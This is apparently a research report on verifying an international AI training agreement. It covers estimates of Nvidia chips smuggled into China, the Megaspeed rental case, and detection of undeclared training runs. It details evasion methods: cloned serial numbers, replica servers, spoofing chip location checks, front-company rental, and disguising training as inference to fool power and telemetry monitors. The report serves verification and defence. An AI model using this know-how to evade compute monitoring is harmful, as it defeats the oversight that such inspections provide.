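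In a rough calculation, using the midpoints of the ranges for the two big cases reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000, and the discount for inaccuracy reduces it again to 153,000. Dividing by a detection rate of 25 percent gives about 610,000, not far from the median of 530,000 from Epoch AI's full simulation. A detection rate of 80 percent would give 190,000, and a rate of 10 percent would give 1.5 million. Epoch AI's interval for this stream is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate.

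The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raises that upper limit to 40,000 for April to July 2025, when a US ban on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, increased demand for smuggled chips. It also assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through vendors journalists could find, and scales up the estimate to include the rest. The result is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

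Epoch AI combines the two estimates by repeatedly drawing a value from each distribution and averaging them, giving more weight to diversion. Because both distributions have a long tail of high values, the combined median is 660,000, while a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000. Averaging also narrows the interval, which would be justified if the two streams were independent. But five cases appear in both, and Epoch AI suspects further overlap between the Super Micro servers and those the Financial Times saw on sale in China.

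The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI bases it partly on the rates for tax evasion (25 percent detected) and corporate fraud (33 percent), reasoning that investigators who catch a repeat offender can reconstruct the earlier deals. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. The report also gives the range inconsistently, as 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. The estimate for the resale stream may be too high, because vendors who talk to journalists may exaggerate and some chips would be counted twice if brokers sell to one another.

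Other estimates are similar, although they rely on much of the same evidence. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI based its resale stream on the CNAS model. ChinaTalk added its own simulation for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024 and got a total of 452,000 H100e. A single news story can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro charges became public.

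Two later claims, if true, would change the estimate in opposite directions. Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. If so, the second-largest case comes off the list. Grunewald also cites allegations that one Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. The overlap with known cases is unclear, but if most of those chips are not already counted, the public cases in April covered only a small part of the trade and the true total is probably in the upper half of Epoch AI's interval.

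The vendors described orders of 200 or 300 chips, and one order of 2,000. This evidence does not show that anyone in China has assembled 100,000 smuggled H100e in one place. A state that wanted a hidden cluster of that size would have to gather chips from many owners, which would involve many more people who could reveal it.

### The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts

In November 2026, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) gave a much larger figure in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*. They wrote that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the weaker models that Nvidia designed for that market. They work at SemiAnalysis, and the number comes from its proprietary model of where every AI chip goes. They gave no time period, uncertainty interval or method.

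The 1.5 GW figure has to be converted to H100e before it can be compared with Epoch AI's estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* allows one kilowatt per chip, which is too little once the server is included. At Epoch AI's 1,453 watts for an H100 with its server and networking, 1.5 GW would run about 1 million H100s. At 2,090 watts for a GB200, it would run 720,000 chips, equivalent to 1.8 million H100e. The low end of this range is well inside Epoch AI's interval, and the analysts may have counted another ten months of smuggling, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

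*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 4, 2026) provides some supporting evidence from trade records. China records imports by where the goods were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it first ships them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia is therefore recorded by China as an import from Taiwan and by Taiwan as an export to Malaysia. By value, China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Many of these are ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is the price of an AI server. The paper estimates the suspicious trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more.

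Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a similar gap for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is a little less than the cost of the reference cluster's hardware. Trade data like these are cheap for an inspectorate to collect and hard for one state to falsify alone, because another state keeps the matching record. They can show that expensive servers are taking an indirect route, but not which chip models the servers contain or where they went after customs.

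### University purchases, transshipment and prosecutions

Some purchases of restricted chips appear in public records because public institutions have to publish their contracts. In *Covert Compute*, a September 2026 report for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) identified 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often small items in large contracts. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a state research institute that bought four A100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2020) as part of a platform for managing communications. Shanghai Maritime University invited bids for two A800s, a version of the A100 made for China, and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards, to control a container terminal remotely.

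Kondi also used Southeast Asian trade records to find 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.4 percent of the cost of the reference cluster. She argues that her findings almost certainly understate the trade, since they include only chips named in a document. Costello (2026) found a wider network, involving 374 companies, in more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records. Searches like these are good at showing that a route exists, but a state hiding a cluster from inspectors would presumably stop publishing the contracts.

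The criminal cases involve far more chips. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Grunewald reports that a Bangkok company, OBON, received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed more than 100 MW of data-center capacity when Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. An inspector could make the same comparison for any large order without entering a building.

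Most of the other cases are smaller. Hao Global handled 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China, according to a plea deal. Another case involves 400 A100s and a company called Janford Realtor. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, a cloud company and official Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation that Epoch AI estimates involved about 10,000 chips. US prosecutors charged six men within three weeks in early 2026, according to CyberScoop. The Information reports that investigators have since raided Super Micro's office in Taiwan.

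According to Grunewald, the warning sign in most of these cases is a little-known company ordering and receiving far more AI chips than its business could use. Chinese financing documents, for example, describe the AI developer Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### Shipment trackers and serial numbers

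In August 2025 Reuters reported that US officials had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to end up in China. A tracker can show where a shipment goes after its official destination, which is valuable evidence in a prosecution. But officials have to pick the shipment in advance, and the tracker stops being useful once someone finds it. Under an agreement, inspectors could attach trackers openly and treat a missing signal as a reason to visit. Even then, someone could remove the chips from the tracked crate or server.

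Serial numbers are a lasting way to identify a machine, and once investigators have identified one, sales records can lead them to the company that sold it. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Bloomberg traced a rack of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips in a Chinese data center back to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte.

Serial numbers are much less reliable for proving that chips are still where they should be. The Information reported in December 2024 that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of diverted servers onto other machines before inspections. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes companies passing audits with replica servers that do not work. Both tricks can fool an inspector who only reads labels. Inspectors would do better to choose machines at random, switch them on, and give each one a calculation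 that only the right number of genuine chips could finish in the time allowed. They could also have each chip sign a message with a secret key stored inside it, provided the chip has one and nobody has copied it.

### Matching the reference cluster with A100s or gaming cards

A state might also use chips that no one monitors because they are old or were sold for gaming. ChinaTalk converts 197,789 A100s to 62,363 H100e, so one A100 equals about 0.315 H100e. At that rate, the reference cluster would need about 317,000 A100s.

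China legally bought almost exactly that many. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 197,789 A100s before the October 2022 controls and 121,077 A800s afterwards, which have the same speed but slower links between chips. The total is about 319,000 chips, or 100,500 H100e. To build the reference cluster from them, a state would have to collect nearly every one, including those that have since broken.

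The number of consumer cards needed to match the reference cluster depends on the numerical precision used. By Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 4090 does about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a third of an H100's speed, so it would take 300,000 cards. Training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds the results in 32-bit to keep rounding errors from accumulating. Nvidia limits its gaming cards to half speed in this mode, which gives the RTX 4090 about 165 trillion operations per second, a sixth of an H100's speed. Matching the cluster would then take 600,000 cards.

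| | H100 | A100 (80 GB) | RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 100,000 | 317,000 | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| Memory per chip | 80 GB | 80 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory speed per chip | 3.4 TB/s | 2 TB/s | 1 TB/s |
| Link to neighboring chips | 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s | About 64 GB/s |
| Power with share of server | 128 MW | About 260 MW | About 180 to 360 MW |

The A100 power figure assumes Nvidia's own eight-chip server, which draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, and the gaming-card figure assumes 600 watts per card. Neither these figures nor the H100 figure includes cooling or the network between servers. A100s would draw about twice as much power as the H100 cluster, and gaming cards would also draw more than the H100s. Using either substitute to avoid the official chip count therefore makes a site easier to find by its electricity use and heat, unless the operator divides it among many places.

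A100s would have enough memory, with three times the H100 cluster's total, but memory is a serious problem for gaming cards. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory for each of the model's weights, to store the weight itself, the correction to it, and running averages that steer later corrections. A model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes, which fits in 200 H100s but takes at least 667 RTX 4090s. The 4090s must constantly exchange results through connections about fourteen times slower than an H100's, so they would spend much of their time waiting. If this cut utilization from 40 to 20 percent, the operator would need 1.2 million cards.

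Large clusters also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, an unexpected fault interrupted the run about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 317,000 A100s would stop about every ten minutes, and old chips probably fail more often than new ones. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not help repair smuggled hardware, but it is unclear how much this would hold back a state with its own good engineers.

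### What such clusters can train

A cluster of A100s can do any kind of training that an H100 cluster can, only more slowly and with more power. Developers trained many of the leading models of 2022 and 2023 on A100s. The main feature A100s lack is 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which can roughly double an H100's training speed. Matching an H100 operator who uses it would take closer to 600,000 A100s.

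Gaming cards are poorly suited to the first and longest stage of training a large model, when all the chips have to combine their results every few seconds. They can train small models, and they can adjust an existing model by changing only a small fraction of its weights. They are also fairly good at work that divides into independent pieces. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and training then rewards the successful ones. Producing the attempts takes much of the computing, and this work can be split among groups of cards. A group of a few dozen can hold a copy of a trillion-weight model at reduced precision and work without exchanging data with the others. Generating text to train another model can be divided in the same way.

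The H20 is more worrying for inspectors. Nvidia legally sold about 1.5 million of them to China, and they count as only 224,000 H100e because they compute slowly. But they have a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers them arguably better than H100s for running a trained model. An inspectorate that ranked chips by H100e alone would pay H20s too little attention.

Scher and Thiergart warn that if someone could pool gaming cards for a large training run, inspectors might have to monitor privately owned computers, which would intrude on people's privacy. They think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an attempt to gather so many cards. That seems right for 600,000 cards in one building, but it is less certain if the cards stay with thousands of owners. In that case, the developer's difficulty is linking scattered chips over ordinary networks.

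### Location checks on chips already sold

Many proposals for tracking chips rely on the chip itself to report its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. With servers in enough cities, this method can confirm that a chip is in the right region, but not which building it is in.

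The method works only if the key stays secret. Anyone who extracts it can have another device answer from the approved location while the chip runs elsewhere. H100s have such a key, but Scher and Thiergart suspect that it would not withstand an attack by a capable state with physical access to the chip. They expect a more secure design to take at least two years, and new chips to take more than another year after that to make up most of the world's stock. The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips and advanced in March 2026.

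Inspectors could ask owners of H100s and newer chips already sold to install software that uses the existing key. This would help with honest owners, but smugglers would decline, and A100s and gaming cards lack the built-in support that Nvidia introduced with the H100.

The alternative is to retrofit existing chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits next to the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They allow one to two years to develop it and another year to manufacture and install it. This could work on chips of any age, but a technician needs physical access to each chip, so it cannot help find missing ones.

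Location checks could still improve the ledger, because every chip that responds can be counted at a known site. Suppose that 95 percent of the 20 million H100e responded. The other million would include broken chips, chips in storage, military systems cut off from the internet, and any that a state was hiding. Inspectors would have to investigate the equivalent of ten reference clusters by other means, and they could not tell from the lack of a response which chips mattered.

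## Clusters hosted abroad through cloud rental and shell companies

Even a perfect chip ledger would record only where every chip is, not who is using it. A developer can run a training job from another continent over the internet, so a state could train a model on chips located in another country, where inspectors have already counted them.

The simplest way for a state to train AI secretly abroad is to rent time on a cloud provider's servers, often by the hour. A state that wants more control can own the provider through a company registered in the host country. It can also split a large order among front companies so that no single contract stands out. A secret training run falls under subgoal 2.A if the host state has declared the data center, and under 2.B if the data center is undeclared.

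### Legal rental and a future breach

Most foreign rental is legal today, even for Chinese companies that US export controls bar from buying the same chips. Grunewald explains that such rental is generally allowed as long as neither the chips' owner nor the owner's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China.

A training agreement would instead test whether someone declared the run. A Chinese company that rented 100,000 chips in Malaysia would comply if it reported what it trained on them. Secretly training a model in a rented building in Norway would violate the agreement, even for an American company that had bought every chip legally.

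The agreement would also have to specify who declares a rented cluster. The host state may not know what tenants run, and the customer's state may be the one cheating. Requiring declarations from both would give inspectors two records to compare, much as they can compare one country's exports with another's imports.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company whose missing chips account for much of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, also provides the best-documented case of rental. It installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies.

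Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg count cited by Grunewald. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s, less than a third as many, have entered mainland China since the United States began allowing those sales in December 2025.

Megaspeed is formally a Singaporean company. Kondi traced a web of beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. The US government lists "7Road International" as an alias of Megaspeed, which separated from the Chinese games company 7Road in 2023. New York Times reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and learned that most of the directors were based in China. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and Grunewald remarks that it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips.

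*Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Reuters reviewed internal records of Megaspeed's deals, with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025 worth about $13.3 billion. This total is much larger than Megaspeed's completed business because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns, appears repeatedly as a customer.

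Some of Megaspeed's orders match the Apex deals. In July 2025 its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 computing modules with Nvidia's GB300 chips for $804 million. A $1.1 billion supplementary agreement, listed among the Apex deals, adds 44,820 petaFLOP per second of capacity. That is exactly 180 per module, the 16-bit speed of a rack of 72 such chips, so Megaspeed probably bought the racks to fulfill that agreement. Speedmatrix also ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips, the same as the number of computing modules covered by one Apex agreement.

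The records list refundable deposits from Apex in March 2025 of $2.12 billion for 615 modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems. Both work out at about $3.45 million per unit, slightly more than the $3.2 million Speedmatrix agreed to pay for each GB300 rack. If Apex advanced the full price of the hardware, it took on much of an owner's financial risk without appearing as the owner.

Speedmatrix is a little-known company, but its largest orders come to about 97,000 H100e, almost as much as the whole reference cluster. This estimate assumes eight chips per server and 72 per GB300 module. Reuters could not determine which orders were filled, who ultimately used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the US licenses that some of the deals may have needed.

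US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) cites a government statement for the events that followed. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive.

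A month later, Speedmatrix ordered the 249 racks from Aivres, a Californian server company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese manufacturer on the US blacklist. If Aivres filled the order, Megaspeed got Nvidia's chips despite Nvidia's refusal to sell.

In late 2025, an audit requested by the US government failed to account for about 50,000 chips. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found there.

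The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then took over and now leads a criminal investigation. Novak (2026), in *Howard Lutnick Doesn’t Want to Stop the Flow of Nvidia Chips Overseas*, relays press accounts that the treasury secretary confronted the commerce secretary over his failure to blacklist Megaspeed, and that the commerce secretary feared a trade war. The administration denied that the confrontation took place.

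On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to its Entity List, so exporters need a license to sell them US technology. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, the rule refers to a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any occurred. By then, at least nearly two years had passed since the investigation began, enough time for the reference cluster to complete its 90-day run at least seven times.

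The attorney general has said that prosecutors found no evidence of a crime by Nvidia or its chief executive, according to Kagi News' *Megaspeed records show $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip contracts amid export probe* (2026). The main claims about Megaspeed itself stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| It imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware | Reported by Bloomberg and cited by C4ADS |
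| It rented computing to Alibaba | Supported by internal records of contracts with Alibaba's subsidiary |
| Chinese owners ultimately control it | Unproven, though C4ADS found possible ties |
| It sent restricted chips to China | US officials suspect it, Megaspeed denies it, and the investigation is open |
| It took part in hidden compute | Not applicable, since no agreement required anyone to declare the computing |

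### The share of China's compute that is smuggled or rented

Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Because this figure includes remote access, which is mostly legal, it is not an estimate of smuggling alone.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check of the estimate, although this is not Grunewald's own calculation. Suppose that China has 2 million H100e on its territory, including 660,000 smuggled. Chinese companies would then have to rent about 440,000 to 630,000 H100e abroad for smuggled and rented chips to make up 45 to 49 percent of everything they use. If smugglers brought in only 290,000, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the companies would have to rent around 900,000.

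Rental on this scale is plausible. The 1,055 units in Apex's two deposit entries would come to about 190,000 H100e if they are 72-chip racks, the entries do not overlap, and Megaspeed delivered them all. But nobody has published a count of rented chips comparable to the sales data for purchased ones, so "almost half" is best treated as an informed guess.

### Tracing the user of a rented cluster

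Detection can start with **customer identity checks**, in which a cloud provider records who signs the contract, who pays and how many chips the customer uses. These checks would have partly worked for Apex, whose link to Alibaba was known. They work less well when the customer resells its capacity, because the provider then knows only the reseller. Megaspeed's records also include about $300 million of cloud-service agreements between its own Singaporean and Malaysian subsidiaries, so an inspector who started from a server might have to trace several contracts to identify the user.

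The checks fail completely if the state controls the provider. Inspectors could ask the building's owner, but landlords often know little about what happens on their premises. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Feldman, 2026) describes colocation, a common arrangement in which several companies lease racks in one facility and share its electricity, cooling and network connections. The landlord can measure a tenant's power use without knowing who the tenant's customers are.

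Splitting an order among front companies evades a reporting threshold more easily than a technical check. If twenty front companies each rented 5,000 chips for 90 days, each would pay only about $21 million at $1.95 per chip-hour. But to train one model, the chips would have to exchange results constantly. A provider that hosted several of these customers could see that supposedly unrelated companies had connected their servers. If the companies used different providers, the chips would have to exchange results between sites.

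**Beneficial-ownership registers** are supposed to name the people behind a company. Many registers list only people who hold more than about 25 percent or control the company in some other way, and rely largely on what the company reports. Some are closed to the public, and a chain of owners may pass through a country that has no useful register. The problem extends beyond small offshore centers. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners. Registers also tend to miss control that comes from lending. Alibaba's reported loan and Apex's deposits could have given Alibaba a great deal of influence over Megaspeed without making Alibaba a shareholder.

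**Payment trails** can reveal that kind of influence. Rent for the reference cluster would come to $4.7 million a day, and banks keep records of transfers this large. Megaspeed's records include monthly service agreements from late 2024 worth $14 million to $16 million each, enough to rent about 10,000 H100s at the same price. But large technology companies spend far more than this on computing for ordinary reasons, so a state could have one of them pay the bill, and the payment would look routine to the bank. Inspectors would need the contract and the usage records to tell what the money bought.

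Network traffic is of limited help in detecting a training run, partly because the data can be moved quickly. The training text for a large model might take up 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 13 hours. The finished model, with a trillion weights at two bytes each, takes less than half an hour to transfer. Encryption hides the contents, and relays can hide the user's location. The pattern of traffic is still a modest clue, because a cluster that serves the public exchanges messages with many users all day, while one that is training can run for weeks with little outside contact.

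**Comparing import value with installed capacity** does not require establishing anyone's identity. This method raised suspicions about OBON in Thailand, but its results for Megaspeed are less clear. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would need roughly 200 MW if they were all H100s and 280 MW if they were all GB200s. The largest Malaysian leases in its records are a 96 MW lease dated May 2025 and a proposed 100 MW lease due in 2026. These figures suggest a shortfall in late 2025, but Megaspeed also had smaller leases and projects in Indonesia and Thailand, and some chips were in warehouses. An inspector would have good reason to ask for a full list of sites, but the apparent shortfall would not prove diversion.

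Even a perfect match would show only that the chips were probably where the company said they were. The tenant could still be using them for a secret training run.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

Governments can compel some operators to hand over customer records, even when the data center is abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied how far this power might reach by compiling a dataset of 775 existing and planned data center projects and the location of each operator's headquarters. The projects are in 123 countries outside the United States and are worth $360 billion in total.

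| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

A state normally has authority over data centers on its own territory. Under the nationality principle of international law, it can also claim authority over its companies' conduct abroad. The United States and China both have laws that can require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government could have a legal claim on about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. They add the 54 percent located in the United States to 48 percent of the 46 percent located elsewhere.

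The calculation uses investment as a rough measure of computing capacity, and the dataset probably undercounts Chinese projects. But the calculation assumes that American companies run none of the projects with no identified operator. If they ran about 75 percent of those, as they do of the others, the total would be almost 90 percent.

China's leverage is much smaller in this dataset. Eight countries, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, had Chinese operators but no American ones, while 26 had American operators but no Chinese ones. In India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, more than $10 billion of projects had no identifiable operator from either country.

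This leverage is useful to inspectors who suspect China, because the US government could order American operators to search their customer records. It is less useful if they suspect the United States, which would find those same operators the obvious choice for running undeclared training abroad. In that case, inspectors would have to rely on the host governments.

The projects without an identified operator are worth about $130 billion, or 37 times the hardware cost of the reference cluster. Many are probably innocent, since planned data centers often have no announced operator yet. But a known operator's headquarters can also be misleading. For example, this method would count Megaspeed as Singaporean. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the deals in Megaspeed's records.

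### Host states outside the agreement

A host state that has not joined the agreement has no duty to declare its data centers or admit inspectors, and its privacy laws may stop operators from cooperating voluntarily. If such states hosted 10 percent of the world's 20 million H100e, 2 million H100e, or twenty reference clusters, would be beyond the reach of inspection. Satellites could find many of the buildings but not identify their tenants.

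The agreement could close part of this gap by requiring each member to declare all large-scale computing that its companies and agencies use, wherever the chips are, and to make its cloud companies report their foreign sites. This would catch an honest mistake or a company acting without its government's knowledge, but a government that had ordered a secret training run would leave it out of its declaration.

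Chip suppliers have more leverage over the host. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had chip information. Members that control the supply could therefore refuse to sell to a data center unless it accepted inspections. A country that wants to expand its computing industry would have a strong incentive to allow them, though that incentive would weaken if another supplier offered comparable chips without conditions.

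### US rules on remote access

American law has focused on who receives a chip, leaving a gap around who uses it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which was meant to bring remote use under export-control law. In June two members introduced a narrower bill, the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Voluntary reports could provide useful tips, but a provider helping to conceal a customer would not send any.

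The Commerce Department moved faster than Congress, issuing an interim final rule on November 16, 2026. The rule covers chips for third-party data centers abroad and extends license requirements to five more countries, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Exporters will need a license to send advanced chips to foreign data centers that provide significant computing power to companies from restricted countries. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect after 90 days, which would be in mid-February 2027. Because the license requirement applies when chips are shipped, it will probably have less effect on the clusters that Chinese companies already rent.

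## Undeclared training inside declared data centers

A state can hide a training run at home, without renting capacity abroad. It can declare a data center, give inspectors the correct address and number of chips, and report the run as something else, which is a failure under subgoal 2.A.

The operator could label the training run as customer service, scientific computing or idle time. Customer service means inference, or running a finished model to answer users' requests. This label offers the most cover because large AI companies use huge numbers of chips for inference.

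### Compute accounting

Inspectors can treat the site's computing as a budget:

chips × time × utilization = declared work + unexplained work

The left side is the total work the site did, calculated from each chip's peak speed and its utilization, the fraction of that speed it achieved. If a site has a million H100s and inspectors cannot explain 5 percent of the work, the unexplained part equals the output of 50,000 chips. That is about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, half of what the reference cluster would produce.

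Scher and Thiergart describe the goal as showing that a data center has too few unexplained chip-hours for a violation, so inspectors don't have to explain all of its work. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, they would have to explain about 97 percent of the work at the million-chip site, but only a little over two thirds at a site a tenth as large.

Utilization is the hardest term to establish. If the chips achieve 40 percent and the operator reports 35, the unreported compute over 90 days is 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the reference cluster's whole run. A five-point difference is well within the normal variation between honest jobs. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilization for a given job among the unsolved research problems.

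Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, investigated whether a power meter inside the fence could provide the total instead. Every operation uses energy, so the energy consumed limits the work done. But the energy per operation depends on the number format and on the data. On an Nvidia A100 it ranged from 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Even when the format was fixed at 16-bit, it varied by a factor of two. If the declared work was cheap, the operator could have spent the difference on something else, up to this limit:

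hidden work ≤ the smaller of (spare energy ÷ energy per hidden operation) and (spare chip time × peak speed)

A busier site uses more energy, which can mask hidden work, but has less free chip time for that work. In the worst case, when declared work uses 42 percent of capacity, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the site's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work can use faster 8-bit arithmetic. This is an upper bound, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hides at least 41 percent.

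If inspectors can re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the bound falls to 5.9 percent in the most favorable case. At the million-chip site, that would still be 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or one and a half reference clusters. A meter is much better at exposing chips falsely declared idle, because the idle A100 drew only 63 to 96 watts of its rated maximum of 400.

### How training differs from inference

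A training step consists of a forward pass (making predictions), a backward pass (working out how each weight should change) and an update (changing the weights). Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it.

| Signal | Training | Inference |
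|---|---|---|
| Power | A regular cycle, about once a second, with a dip while chips exchange results | Irregular, following users' requests |
| Memory | About 16 bytes per weight | One or two bytes per weight, plus working memory for each conversation |
| Network | All the chips combine their results at every step | Most traffic stays within groups of up to a few hundred chips |

Several research teams have trained software to recognize these differences. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and taught the software to recognize them. It caught every disguise it had been trained on, but did worse against new ones from an attacker who had studied an earlier version. The method also depends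 on unfalsified readings, and the operator controls the machines that supply them.

An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They found that the weight update is the clearest sign of training. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic units are less active and the power briefly dips. The four methods they used to disguise training reduced its speed by 28 to 69 percent, so an operator who used one would need more chips or more time.

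Nobody is likely to put a probe on each of a million chips, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the once-a-second cycle in the power draw of a whole facility. The cycle drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so they used a method from sonar for tracking a drifting tone. The most effective disguise required 93 percent more computing to train a small model equally well.

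*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tried to recognize the declared work instead. Inspectors record a chip doing each kind of work on the operator's list, then flag anything that looks different. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) had already suggested using cloud customers' declarations as a reference. The method needs no examples of hidden training, and it can also detect when an operator falsely claims to be doing scientific computing. However, if the reference recordings are contaminated with training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any warning. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and then test the monitor with their own training runs.

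| Study | Sensor | Overall result | Hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% caught |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, at least 98% with an added rule for the power dip |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility meter | At least 96% caught, 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows caught, but 87% of runs within a day |
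| Kimpson | Current probe, one chip and one small model | At least 99.9% caught, 0.6% false alarms during text generation | Not tested against an operator who adapts to the monitor |

Even these low error rates would produce many false alarms at a large site. If 3 percent of a million chips doing declared work set off false alarms, inspectors would see 30,000 flagged at any moment, compared with 50,000 in the hidden run. Real training would stand out as thousands of connected chips working in step for weeks, but false alarms can cluster too. Kimpson and colleagues point out that processing documents in bulk may produce the same regular cycle as training.

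The simulated facility is also an easier case than the million-chip site. Its main job used 90 percent of the computing power, and the simulation treated several small training runs, which together used 5 percent, as permitted background. The hidden run in the example would be no larger than that background, so inspectors would probably need a separate meter for each section of the building.

### Reinforcement learning

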